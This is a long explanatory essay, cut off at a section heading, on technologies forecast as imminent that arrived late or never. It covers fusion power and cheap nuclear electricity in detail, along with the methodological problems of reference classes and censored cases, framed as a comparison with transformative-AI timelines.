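# Technologies forecast as imminent that arrived decades late or never

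## What counts as an imminent forecast and as a late arrival

Informed people expected fusion power, cheap nuclear electricity, machine translation and human-level AI to arrive within a few years or decades. Some of these people were the scientists and officials in charge of the work. Each technology arrived decades late or has still not arrived.

These old cases are now relevant to forecasts of *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters think it is very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Anyone who believes a date like that has a reason to drop investments that pay off slowly.

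Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. He thinks AI will more likely than not end humanity within a decade, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). If he is wrong, he will have given up retirement savings. For example, ten yearly payments of $10,000, at a return of 5% after inflation, grow to about $126,000, and to about $334,000 after another twenty years.

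Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposed a milder rule, which is to multiply the normal amount of savings by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. Someone who gives AI an 80% chance of arriving by then would save a fifth as much as usual. But the savings matter most if AI hasn't arrived by retirement, and in that case the saver has only a fifth of what they need. When Annapurna (2026) asked an online forum *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, one reply argued that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

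Organisations face the same choice with more money. In April 2025 the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), conceded that people who expect AGI at a different date might disagree. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, urged funders in other fields, such as animal welfare, to plan for transformative AI within five years if they give it even a 25–60% chance. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compared arrival dates of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Outreach to high school students looks much less valuable if the date is 2027. But some work for the later dates needs an early start, so a funder who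 puts it off in case the date is 2027 will have lost time if the date is later.

What all these people lack is a good account of what happened to those who acted on earlier forecasts of this kind.

### The terms

An *imminent forecast* is a public forecast, made by people in a position to know or to fund the technology, that it will arrive within about 25 years. This excludes novelists and most professional futurists. The 25-year limit is a little arbitrary, but it covers the typical forecast. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away.

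The *due date* is the latest year by which the forecasters expected the technology. If an engineer in 1960 expected something in ten to twenty years, the due date was 1980. The *overrun* is the number of years between the due date and arrival. The *waiting period* runs from the first imminent forecast to arrival, or to today if the technology has not arrived. A technology that engineers first promised in 1960 for 1980, and delivered in 1980, had a waiting period of twenty years, which investors had to fund, but no overrun, because the forecast was accurate.

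Real forecasts are seldom this clear. Big Think quotes a 1966 article in *Time* about a study by RAND, an American research institute, in which 82 scientists agreed that a permanent lunar base would exist "long before AD 2000". The latest due date this allows is 2000, which makes the base at least 26 years late so far. But 2000 was 34 years after the forecast, too far off to count as imminent, unless "long before" meant 1990 or so. Whoever classifies the forecast has to choose a due date, and the size of the overrun depends on that choice.

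A *date-dependent investment* is money, facilities or a career commitment that is worthwhile only if the technology arrives by about a certain year. One example is a factory that makes fuel for a type of reactor nobody has built yet. Shares in today's leading AI companies are partly date-dependent because, as Forethought points out, a longer wait leaves more time for a slump in AI or for rivals to overtake those companies. Retirement savings are worth most if the AI does not arrive, so a person who stops saving has also made a date-dependent bet, even without buying anything.

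*Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. This definition depends on what the AI can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so one could arrive some years before the other.

### Four levels of arrival

"Arrival" can mean at least four things. The first is a laboratory demonstration, which shows that the technology works at all, perhaps only once and under expert supervision. The second is a working product that people outside the laboratory can use. The third, which may come later, is a product that competes on cost, so that buyers choose it without a subsidy or a special reason. The last is a large change in the economy.

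The gaps between these levels can be long. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* separates invention, innovation (making the invention practical and reliable) and deployment, and says that hardware, energy, data and the need to fit in with old systems can all cause delays. It argues that even if an AI found a very cheap way to grow cultured meat, companies would probably need years to build the plants. A commenter disagreed, arguing that AI could also design faster ways to build, and that investors could put up many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. This objection is fair, so we can't simply assume that the gaps seen with past technologies will apply to AI.

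A 1964 forecast about computers shows how much the level matters. Forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. In the 1970s lawyers and librarians could already pay to search central databases over a telephone line, so the first working product arrived on time. Billions of people had access only around 2010, so the large change in the economy came about two decades late.

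A critic can therefore make almost any forecast look bad by choosing a high level, and the forecaster can defend it by switching to a lower one. The overrun is meaningful only at the level the forecasters had in mind, if they said enough to identify it. Investors also have to consider which level their investment depends on. If they built a factory expecting cheap mass production, a successful laboratory demonstration won't earn their money back.

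### The choice of reference class

The natural way to estimate the odds that transformative AI will arrive by its forecast date, or not long after, is to take a set of past forecast technologies and count how many arrived that promptly. That set is called a *reference class*, and the choice of which cases to include can determine the estimate.

In an invented example, eight of twenty past forecasts concerned software and twelve concerned large physical plants. Six of the eight software technologies arrived within ten years of the due date, as did three of the twelve plants. If AI belongs with software, its estimated chance of arriving within ten years of its due date is 75%. If it belongs with the plants, because it needs chip factories and power stations, the estimate is 25%. Using the whole set gives 45%. All three estimates are calculated correctly, but someone planning for retirement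 would act quite differently on each.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Most people treat this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability by how often things happen, but Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it. These include subjectivism, which treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling a forecast a personal estimate.

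If the class includes only cases that closely resemble AI, hardly any are left. Earlier forecasts about AI itself are an obvious candidate, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, asked whether people should adjust their present views to correct for patterns in them. But those forecasts all concern one technology, so they are more like many forecasts about a single case than many separate cases. A wide class has plenty of cases, but most are only loosely like AI.

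### Unfinished cases

Some technologies in any reference class will not have arrived yet. For these *unfinished cases*, which statisticians call censored, we know only the minimum overrun.

Technologies that still haven't arrived are easy to miscount in two ways. In another invented example, three of five technologies arrived 5, 10 and 15 years after their due dates, and the other two are still missing 40 and 60 years after theirs. Leaving out the missing two gives an average delay of 10 years, which is far too low because it excludes the longest waits. 'Never' is also the wrong label for them, because it implies that two in five technologies are impossible, and the evidence doesn't support that when one of them might arrive next year.

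A better method counts the years each technology has been overdue, whether or not it has arrived. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a technology arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. In the example there were three arrivals in 5 + 10 + 15 + 40 + 60 = 130 overdue years, or about 2.3% a year. Leaving out the two technologies that have not arrived would give three arrivals in 30 years, or 10% a year. At 10% a year, an overdue technology has about a 65% chance of arriving within the next decade. At 2.3% the chance is about 21%, which is still higher than the zero assumed by people who have written the technology off.

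This simple version assumes that the hazard rate is the same every year and for every technology, which is doubtful. Progress may raise the rate, but a very long wait may be a sign that the technology is impossible. Still, making a doubtful assumption about the unfinished cases is much better than leaving them out.

A forecast can also be unfinished because its date has not yet arrived. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for predictions up to 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, as Muehlhauser explains. The published scores therefore mostly covered forecasts of five years or less, and they are good evidence about those forecasts but very little evidence about the range in which imminent forecasts fall.

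### Why famous failures are poor evidence

The main hazard in studying this subject is that people remember famous failures, such as fusion, because they failed, and rarely mention technologies that arrived on schedule.

Selecting examples this way can support opposite conclusions. People who want to show that experts are too pessimistic cite the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who said in 1957 that people would never travel to the Moon, twelve years before the first crewed landing. Those who want to show that experts are too optimistic cite the predicted lunar base, or Herbert Simon's forecast in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

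Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI risk, used a well-known set of pessimistic forecasts about flight and nuclear energy to argue that experts' denials deserve little trust. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, replied that anyone looking for four such failures would find them almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. That seems correct, since even a 1% failure rate among ten thousand forecasts leaves a hundred failures to choose from. These examples show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens.

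Aird also thought the individual cases were less clear than they looked. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when pressed he put the chance at ten percent, and things with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. Commenters disagreed, and one argued that if Fermi gave only ten percent four years before he ran the first reactor, he must have lacked most of the information he needed, so forecasting new technology really is hard. That is a good point about Fermi, but it doesn't address the argument about selection.

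There is some evidence that this distorts the record in AI. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared six early public statements with a survey of 63 researchers by the computer scientist Donald Michie, and the surveyed researchers were apparently more pessimistic. The comparison is rough, partly because the survey seems to have offered no answers between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that the well-known quotations did not reflect what typical researchers believed.

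One way to reduce the bias of picking failures by hand is to choose the list of forecasters before looking at their results. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one whose predictions were old enough to judge had a poor record. Some bias may remain, since a person may well become a famous futurist by making startling predictions.

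### What each kind of evidence can show

The history of a single technology can explain why a date slipped and what people did while they waited, but it can't show how often dates slip. Financial accounts are better than memoirs for measuring the damage because they record who paid and how much was lost, although a project can lose money for reasons unrelated to its date. Expert estimates collected over many years can show whether the expected date recedes as time passes, but they are weak evidence for the date itself, given that Armstrong and Sotala could not tell experts' predictions apart from those of non-experts. Forecasts scored afterwards come closest to giving a true failure rate, provided the collection includes successes that drew little attention. Good collections are rare because many old forecasts are too vague to score or came without any stated confidence. Statistical models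 can combine finished and unfinished cases to estimate odds for the years ahead, but the odds depend on the reference class used. Comparisons between AI and the older technologies are arguments about which reference class AI belongs to, and so about which existing numbers to believe, rather than a source of new ones.

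## Fusion power, forecast since the 1950s

Fusion is the usual example of a technology whose expected arrival keeps getting later. There is unusually good evidence of why one fusion forecast failed, because in 1976 US officials published a schedule for a fusion power station, with a budget for every year, and there is a record of what Congress then paid.

### What a fusion plant needs

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only at very high speed, so reactors must heat the fuel into a plasma, a gas in which the electrons have separated from the nuclei. The plasma would cool at once if it touched a wall, so most designs hold it in a magnetic field. Others use lasers to compress a fuel pellet so fast that it fuses before it flies apart.

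The plasma in a fusion reactor must be hot and dense enough and have a long enough confinement time, which is roughly how long it keeps its heat. A magnetic reactor needs a temperature of about 100 million degrees Celsius, a density of some 300 trillion particles per cubic centimetre (about an eighty-thousandth that of air) and a confinement time of at least a second.

The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 how these quantities are related. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his reasoning in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. A burning plasma heats itself through the fast helium nuclei that its reactions produce. Both this heating and the energy the plasma radiates away rise with the square of the density, so the temperature alone determines which is larger. For deuterium and tritium, self-heating exceeds radiation above about 50 million degrees.

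Heat also leaks out. A plasma of density n and temperature T holds an energy of 3nT in each unit of volume and loses it over the confinement time τ. It can keep itself hot only if

nτ ≥ 3T / (¼⟨σv⟩E − C√T)

where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature, E is the energy each reaction leaves in the plasma, and C√T accounts for radiation. This is the Lawson criterion. A designer can meet it with a thin plasma held for seconds or a very dense one held for a fraction of a billionth of a second. No density or holding time will make up for a plasma that is too cold.

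Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel to heat it. Q = 1 is called scientific breakeven. A power station needs a much higher Q because it loses energy converting heat into electricity and running its own magnets or lasers. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that magnetic designs will probably need a Q of about 20 and laser designs about 100.

In the 1950s physicists expected magnetic fields to hold the plasma fairly easily. But a plasma carries electric currents, and a small bend in it can change the field so that the bend grows until the plasma hits the wall. Theorists learned to explain and prevent the worst of these instabilities, but experimenters then found that turbulence carried heat out much faster than simple theory predicted. Nobody could be sure how a larger and hotter plasma would behave without building a machine to test it. Each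 machine took years to build and cost more than the last.

### Forecasts from 1955 to 1980

In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades, or by 1975. Read literally, this came true about twenty years late, when large experiments produced millions of watts of fusion power for a second or so. But Bhabha thought fusion would solve the world's energy problems, so he evidently meant a practical source of power, which is now 51 years overdue.

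In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, was giving off neutrons, as a fusing plasma should. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot plasma. Within months the team found that they came from a few nuclei that instabilities had accelerated to high speed. The plasma as a whole was far too cold for fusion, so the result offered no route to a reactor.

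The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their research later that year, partly because all three were stuck. Progress was slow until the late 1960s, when Soviet physicists reported much better confinement in the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. By 1968 engineers such as David Rose at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were studying what a power station built around such a plasma would require. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, governments wanted new sources of energy quickly.

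The most detailed forecast of the period is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the US fusion programme. The plan described five funding paths, called Logics, and gave each a different date for a demonstration reactor, meaning a power station good enough to show that commercial ones could follow.

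| Path | Pace of funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III (reference) | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path V, the crash programme, was the most expensive in total. Among the three paths below it, the slower ones cost slightly more, because most of the money was for running laboratories year after year. Path II took twelve years longer than path IV and cost about $1.5 billion more, but it needed less money each year, and Congress voted on budgets a year at a time. On path I, the planners warned, "a practical fusion power system might never be built."

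Four years later Congress adopted roughly the reference date but put off much of the spending that planners had attached to it. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980, set a goal of an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that lawmakers intended spending to double from $394 million in 1981 to $788 million in 1988. Even if those are 1981 dollars, the 1988 figure is about $565 million in 1978 dollars, less than the $879 million that ERDA's reference path required that year.

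### Was money the cause?

Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that prepared the 1976 plan, later argued that fusion was late because governments had not paid for it. His *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) compares the plan with the budgets that followed. Dean was defending his own forecast, but the figures support him. The table below takes the planned amounts from ERDA, the actual budgets for 1981 and 1983 from GAO, and the later budgets from Dean, converted to 1978 dollars with the US consumer price index.

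| Fiscal year | Planned on the reference path (1978 dollars) | Actual budget (dollars of the day) | Actual budget (1978 dollars) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $648 million | $394 million | $283 million | 44% |
| 1983 | $715 million | $466 million | $305 million | 43% |
| 1990 | $746 million | $318 million | $159 million | 21% |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $365 million | $156 million | 15% |
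| 1997 | $703 million | $225 million | $91 million | 13% |

The programme received less than half of the planned amount in each of these years. By 1990 its budget was back to about the figure ERDA listed for 1976, before the planned increases began. The Department of Energy, which had taken over ERDA's work, told the auditors in 1983 that it no longer planned to build either of the reactors Congress had asked for. It said it would build one intermediate-sized machine instead, but it never did.

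The 1998 date is hard to score because the forecast was conditional on funding that did not come. Counting it as a 28-year overrun is unfair to the planners, who also described what might happen at low funding and have been right so far. But their reference path can't be counted as a success just because nobody tried it. To judge that part of the forecast, we need to know what besides funding had to go right.

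The schedule had little slack. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), at Princeton, to start in mid-1981, but planned to begin work on its successor in 1979, two years before TFTR could produce any results. The successor would finish in 1985, followed by an experimental reactor generating net electricity in 1991 and the demonstration plant in 1998. The planners also worked out a pessimistic case for tokamaks, in which poorer results in physics or engineering delayed the plant only to 2005. If the results were worse still, they proposed to reassess in 1982 and gave no date for the plant.

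Fusion researchers in 1976 knew how much physics they had yet to work out. Nuclei in their tokamaks reached 5 to 15 million degrees, but a reactor would need about 100 million. They were heating the nuclei with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, while a reactor might need 100 megawatts. Theory also predicted that heat would escape differently once the electrons passed 10 to 20 million degrees, a range researchers had only begun to explore with the newest machine.

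The government did build TFTR, so it gives some idea of how the schedule would have fared with funding. ERDA had estimated its cost at $228 million, including inflation. By the time it produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late, the cost had reached $314 million. Neither the delay nor the extra cost was remarkable for a new kind of machine. The scientific results fell further short of the plan. The Department of Energy hoped to reach scientific breakeven in 1986, but TFTR ran until 1997 and never produced more than about a quarter of the power used to heat its plasma. With more money, the programme might have solved some of its problems sooner, but tokamaks were already getting the largest share of the funding.

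Materials were a separate difficulty. When deuterium and tritium fuse, neutrons carry off 80% of the energy and knock atoms out of place in whatever surrounds the plasma. ERDA assigned one of its groups to "develop (or invent)" materials that could withstand this and still allow a reactor to produce electricity economically. The planners budgeted for neutron sources and a $500 million test reactor to find out which materials would last. Money mattered, and the department told the auditors that cuts had slowed the work, but paying for tests could not guarantee that any material would pass them.

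Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, show why the wall matters so much to the price of electricity. They calculate the share of time that a plant can run as

U = 1 / (1 + rP/X)

where r is the time needed to replace the wall, P is the fusion power passing through each square metre of it, and X is the total energy a square metre can take before it fails. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that X is 10 megawatt-years and a replacement takes one year. At 2.5 megawatts per square metre the wall lasts four years and the plant runs 80% of the time. If the operator doubles the power, the wall lasts two years and the plant runs 67% of the time. Output then rises by only two-thirds, and the operator has to buy walls two-thirds more often. A plasma with an excellent Q could still lose money this way.

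ERDA's planners assumed they could eventually build a plant that "extrapolates readily to commercial reactors". Dean acknowledges that by the early 1990s many fusion scientists doubted a tokamak could be that plant. A tokamak is shaped like a doughnut, and the equipment threaded through its hole makes damaged parts awkward to reach and replace.

Lack of money was only partly an outside cause of the delays. Budgets fell because the energy crisis had ended, but also because Congress lost patience with the programme's slow progress. Delays therefore led to cuts, which caused further delays.

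A lack of money is enough to explain why there was no demonstration plant in 1998. With full funding, the United States would probably have built a larger reactor than TFTR and learned about materials much earlier. But putting a plant on the grid by 1998 also required every machine to work almost at the first attempt, which TFTR failed to do.

### The wait

The programme kept receiving new target dates for a while. In 1990 a government advisory panel proposed 2025 for a demonstration plant, assuming that the budget would nearly double by 1996 and that the country would build a compact tokamak to reach ignition, the point at which a plasma heats itself. The country did not build the tokamak, and in 1996 Congress cut the budget by a third, from $365 million to $244 million.

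Some members of Congress were openly hostile by then. At a hearing that March, Dana Rohrabacher, chair of the House subcommittee responsible for energy research, complained of a "40-year, $14 billion" programme that set no priorities for its future spending, according to the American Institute of Physics news report *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996). The total he thought excessive was well under half of the $15 billion, or about $36 billion in 1996 dollars, that ERDA's planners had wanted for the 21-year reference path.

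Congress told the Department of Energy to stop running its fusion programme to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department removed most of the industry members from its fusion advisory committee, and the committee drew up a restructured programme with no target date for a power plant. Officials moved the fusion budget from the energy account to the science account. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) closed in 1997. In 1999 Michael Holland, the White House budget examiner for fusion, told researchers that his office would judge their work on scientific excellence, as it did high energy physics.

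The change hurt reactor engineering more than plasma physics. The value of the engineering work depended on when a reactor would be built, since a better way to replace a reactor wall is of little use until then. Dean described what remained of this work in 2004 as a skeleton. Plasma physics survived because it had value regardless of the date. Dean wrote that most of the scientists and new students still wanted to produce energy but now had to justify their experiments as pure science.

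The main hope for a larger machine was ITER, an international tokamak that grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. ITER is designed to reach a Q of 10 but not to generate electricity. The United States left in 1998 on Congress's orders and rejoined in 2003. The partners chose a site in southern France in 2005 and signed the final agreement in 2006, when they expected a first plasma in 2016. They later postponed this to about 2020 and then to 2025. In 2024 they announced that research would begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. The start of operations had slipped by eighteen years since the 2006 agreement, though the machine now planned for 2034 will be more complete than the one promised for 2016.

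Problems other than money also delayed ITER. The pandemic slowed its suppliers, and engineers found badly fitting sections of the vacuum vessel and cracked cooling pipes after the parts had reached France. ITER's cost also casts doubt on the 1976 estimates. ERDA allowed $800 million, or roughly $4 billion today, for an experimental reactor that would generate net electricity. ITER will cost well over €20 billion and generate none. Sharing the manufacturing among dozens of countries has raised the cost, but probably not fivefold.

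The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is a better test of the argument that fusion is late because it lacked money, since NIF was well funded. The government built this laser mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them, and paid for it from the weapons budget while magnetic fusion was losing funds. Its builders expected to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010, but did not succeed until 5 December 2022, about twelve years late. Their computer models had overestimated how evenly the laser could crush the pellet, and researchers needed a decade of experiments to correct this.

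The 2022 NIF shot reached a Q of 1.5, making it the first controlled fusion experiment to pass scientific breakeven. By April 2025 the NIF team had reached 4.13, as Wurzel and Hsu (2025) report in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. A laser power plant probably needs a Q of 100, about 24 times higher. Q also counts only the input energy that reaches the target. In the 2022 shot, the lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and fusion released about 3, but the equipment drew some 300 from the grid.

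Fusion research did not supply electricity by 2000, but it did produce a good deal of knowledge. In the early 1970s, experiments produced a tenth of a watt of fusion power for a hundredth of a second. By the mid-1990s, they produced more than ten million watts for about a second, which is ten billion times as much energy. In 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, released a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in a single experiment. That is about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, and researchers used nearly three times as much energy to heat the plasma.

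### Private companies and their dates in 2026

Private investors have taken up the timetable that Congress abandoned. Tracey (2026), in *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*, puts private investment since 2021 at $14.24 billion, with almost a third of it arriving in the twelve months to July 2026. That year's total is worth roughly $900 million in 1978 dollars, about as much as ERDA's planners wanted for the costliest years of the reference path. Investors have divided the money among many companies and designs, so their spending does not replicate ERDA's plan, but a general shortage of funds is a weaker excuse than it was in the 1990s.

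About 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s, as Banks reported in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The firms use these forecasts to raise money, although they presumably also know their own machines best.

Private fusion companies have some new technology. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. Magnets made from newer superconductors reach much higher fields than ITER's, so a company can build a smaller tokamak faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which came out of MIT, is building one called SPARC in Massachusetts, with a minimum goal of a Q of 2. In 2021 the company expected to demonstrate net energy by 2025. By early 2026 it expected a first plasma in 2027. This delay is small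 by ITER's standards, and SPARC should soon show whether the approach works in the laboratory. SPARC will not produce electricity, which the company has left to a later plant.

Many other companies have chosen alternatives to the tokamak that have so far reached lower temperatures and poorer confinement, hoping they will be cheaper to build and maintain. Pacific Fusion, which uses powerful electrical pulses to compress its fuel, broke ground in August 2026 on a $1 billion campus in New Mexico. According to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026), the company aims to produce more fusion energy by 2030 than the machine stores at the start of a shot. That is a stricter test than the one NIF passed, because it counts energy that never reaches the fuel, but meeting it would still be a laboratory result.

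Helion, a company in Washington state valued at $15.5 billion in its latest funding round, has set the most aggressive date. It has agreed to start supplying Microsoft with electricity from a plant called Orion in 2028. Helion first said that Polaris, the prototype before Orion, could demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Polaris did not do so that year, and the company now describes the aim as "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could achieve while consuming far more than it generates.

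Helion has also removed from its website a prediction that its Orion plant would begin producing electricity by 2028, according to Neuhauser (2026) in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. The site now says Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, but doesn't define the term. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference over the summer that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and an executive acknowledged that this would take until at least 2029 or 2030. The contract with Microsoft requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying any power, so Helion could perhaps meet its deadline without delivering what people understood it to be promising when it announced the deal.

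Helion said it made the change for Polaris because "net electricity" had no clear definition in the industry and caused confusion. But the term is common, and most people in the field would take it to mean what Helion's original announcement implied.

Some physicists think the problem is more serious than a delay. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions looked wrong "by orders of magnitude". He described himself as on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. If the electrons heat up too, they radiate the energy away. Helion replies that it can recover its energy before the fuel cools,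 and far more efficiently than older estimates allow. This is hard for outsiders to check because Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do. Measuring the electricity that goes into Polaris and comes back out would settle much of the argument.

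## Cheap nuclear electricity

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Critics of nuclear power have quoted him ever since. The technology arrived on time, and by the late 1950s nuclear power stations were supplying electricity from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. But forecasters were wrong about how cheap the electricity would be and how many power stations countries would build.

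### What Strauss meant

Defenders of the industry often say that Strauss was talking about fusion. Donald Hintz, chairman of a nuclear trade group, said so at a conference in 2003. The argument goes back at least to 1980, when an earlier trade group pointed out that Strauss championed the AEC's fusion research and could not have named it in 1954 because it was still secret.

Strauss's remark seems to have been about fission. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that nothing in Strauss's papers suggests he had fusion in mind. His staff had proposed material about the AEC's fission reactors, and the speech dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked him about the remark and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he said the day might be "close at hand". When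 he made the fusion programme public in 1955, he stressed that fusion power was a very long way off.

Strauss also told the science writers that a government body should not make predictions and that he was speaking only for himself. He gave no date, so nobody can calculate how late the forecast is. Ebinger (2011) writes in *Three Strikes and Out?* that Strauss promised the free-flowing electricity within fifteen years, but the fifteen years in the speech apparently referred to the time since the discovery of fission.

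Electricity companies rejected the idea at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make bills harder to explain. The government's plans were also modest. In 1954 it chose to build its first full-sized nuclear plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, although the plant had no chance of producing power at an economic price (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986).

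The remark is therefore poor evidence that experts in 1954 were too optimistic. Later experts made much larger mistakes in less memorable documents, and utilities relied on those documents when spending money.

### Forecasts of capacity

The commercial market for nuclear plants opened in 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a large plant from General Electric at a price that seemed to make its electricity cheaper than coal power. Other utilities followed, and forecasters began raising their estimates of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have by 1980. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, collected these estimates for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The estimates are in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. According to *Nuclear Power Development*, by Krymm and Charpentier, the United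 States had 49.7 GW at the start of 1979. It had about 52 GW at the end of 1980.

| Year of forecast | US capacity forecast for 1980 | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 GW | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 GW | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 GW | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 GW | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 GW | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 GW | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 GW | 2.0 |

These forecasts got worse for nine years, even as the date they were predicting for drew closer. The oldest was the most accurate, though it was too low. In 1962 forecasters had only a few small reactors to go by. By 1970 they had a long list of orders, and they seem to have treated an order as almost equivalent to a finished power station.

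The 1974 figure was off by a factor of two, and it is the hardest to excuse. The AEC then estimated that a plant took eight years from contract to operation, so utilities had already ordered almost every plant that could open by 1980. Forecasters only had to predict how quickly builders would finish those plants, not what anyone would invent or buy.

The forecasts for 2000 were further off.

| Forecaster and date | Area | Forecast for 2000 | Actual |
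|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, December 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 GW | 98 GW |
| AEC, December 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 GW | about 350 GW |
| IAEA, about 1975 | World | 3,600 GW (maximum 5,300) | about 350 GW |
| IAEA, about 1980 | World | 1,030–1,650 GW | about 350 GW |

To reach 3,600 GW, the world would have had to open about 140 GW of new reactors every year for 25 years. In 1974, a record year up to then, utilities worldwide ordered 53 GW. By 1977 they were ordering less than 14 GW a year. The IAEA kept cutting its forecasts, and its low estimate for 2000 fell by about another 300 GW between 1980 and 1987, as Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues show in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power*.

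Goodman and Krymm warned that past forecasts had been "a function of the optimism of the forecaster", and they listed financing, licensing and public opposition as obstacles. But the price of oil had just quadrupled, and they calculated that fuel for a nuclear plant cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. At that rate, a nuclear plant would repay its extra building cost within three or four years, even if that extra cost was the highest then thought possible.

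They and nearly everyone else also expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. US demand had been rising by about 7% a year, which would have multiplied it by 5.8 between 1974 and 2000. It grew by about 3% a year instead, which multiplied it by 2.2. This slower growth explains only part of the error. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a federal forecast of 1,200 GW of US nuclear capacity in 2000. Scaling that down for the slower growth in demand gives about 450 GW, still more than four times the actual figure. The plants also cost far more than their buyers expected, which explains most of the rest.

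### Why the plants cost so much

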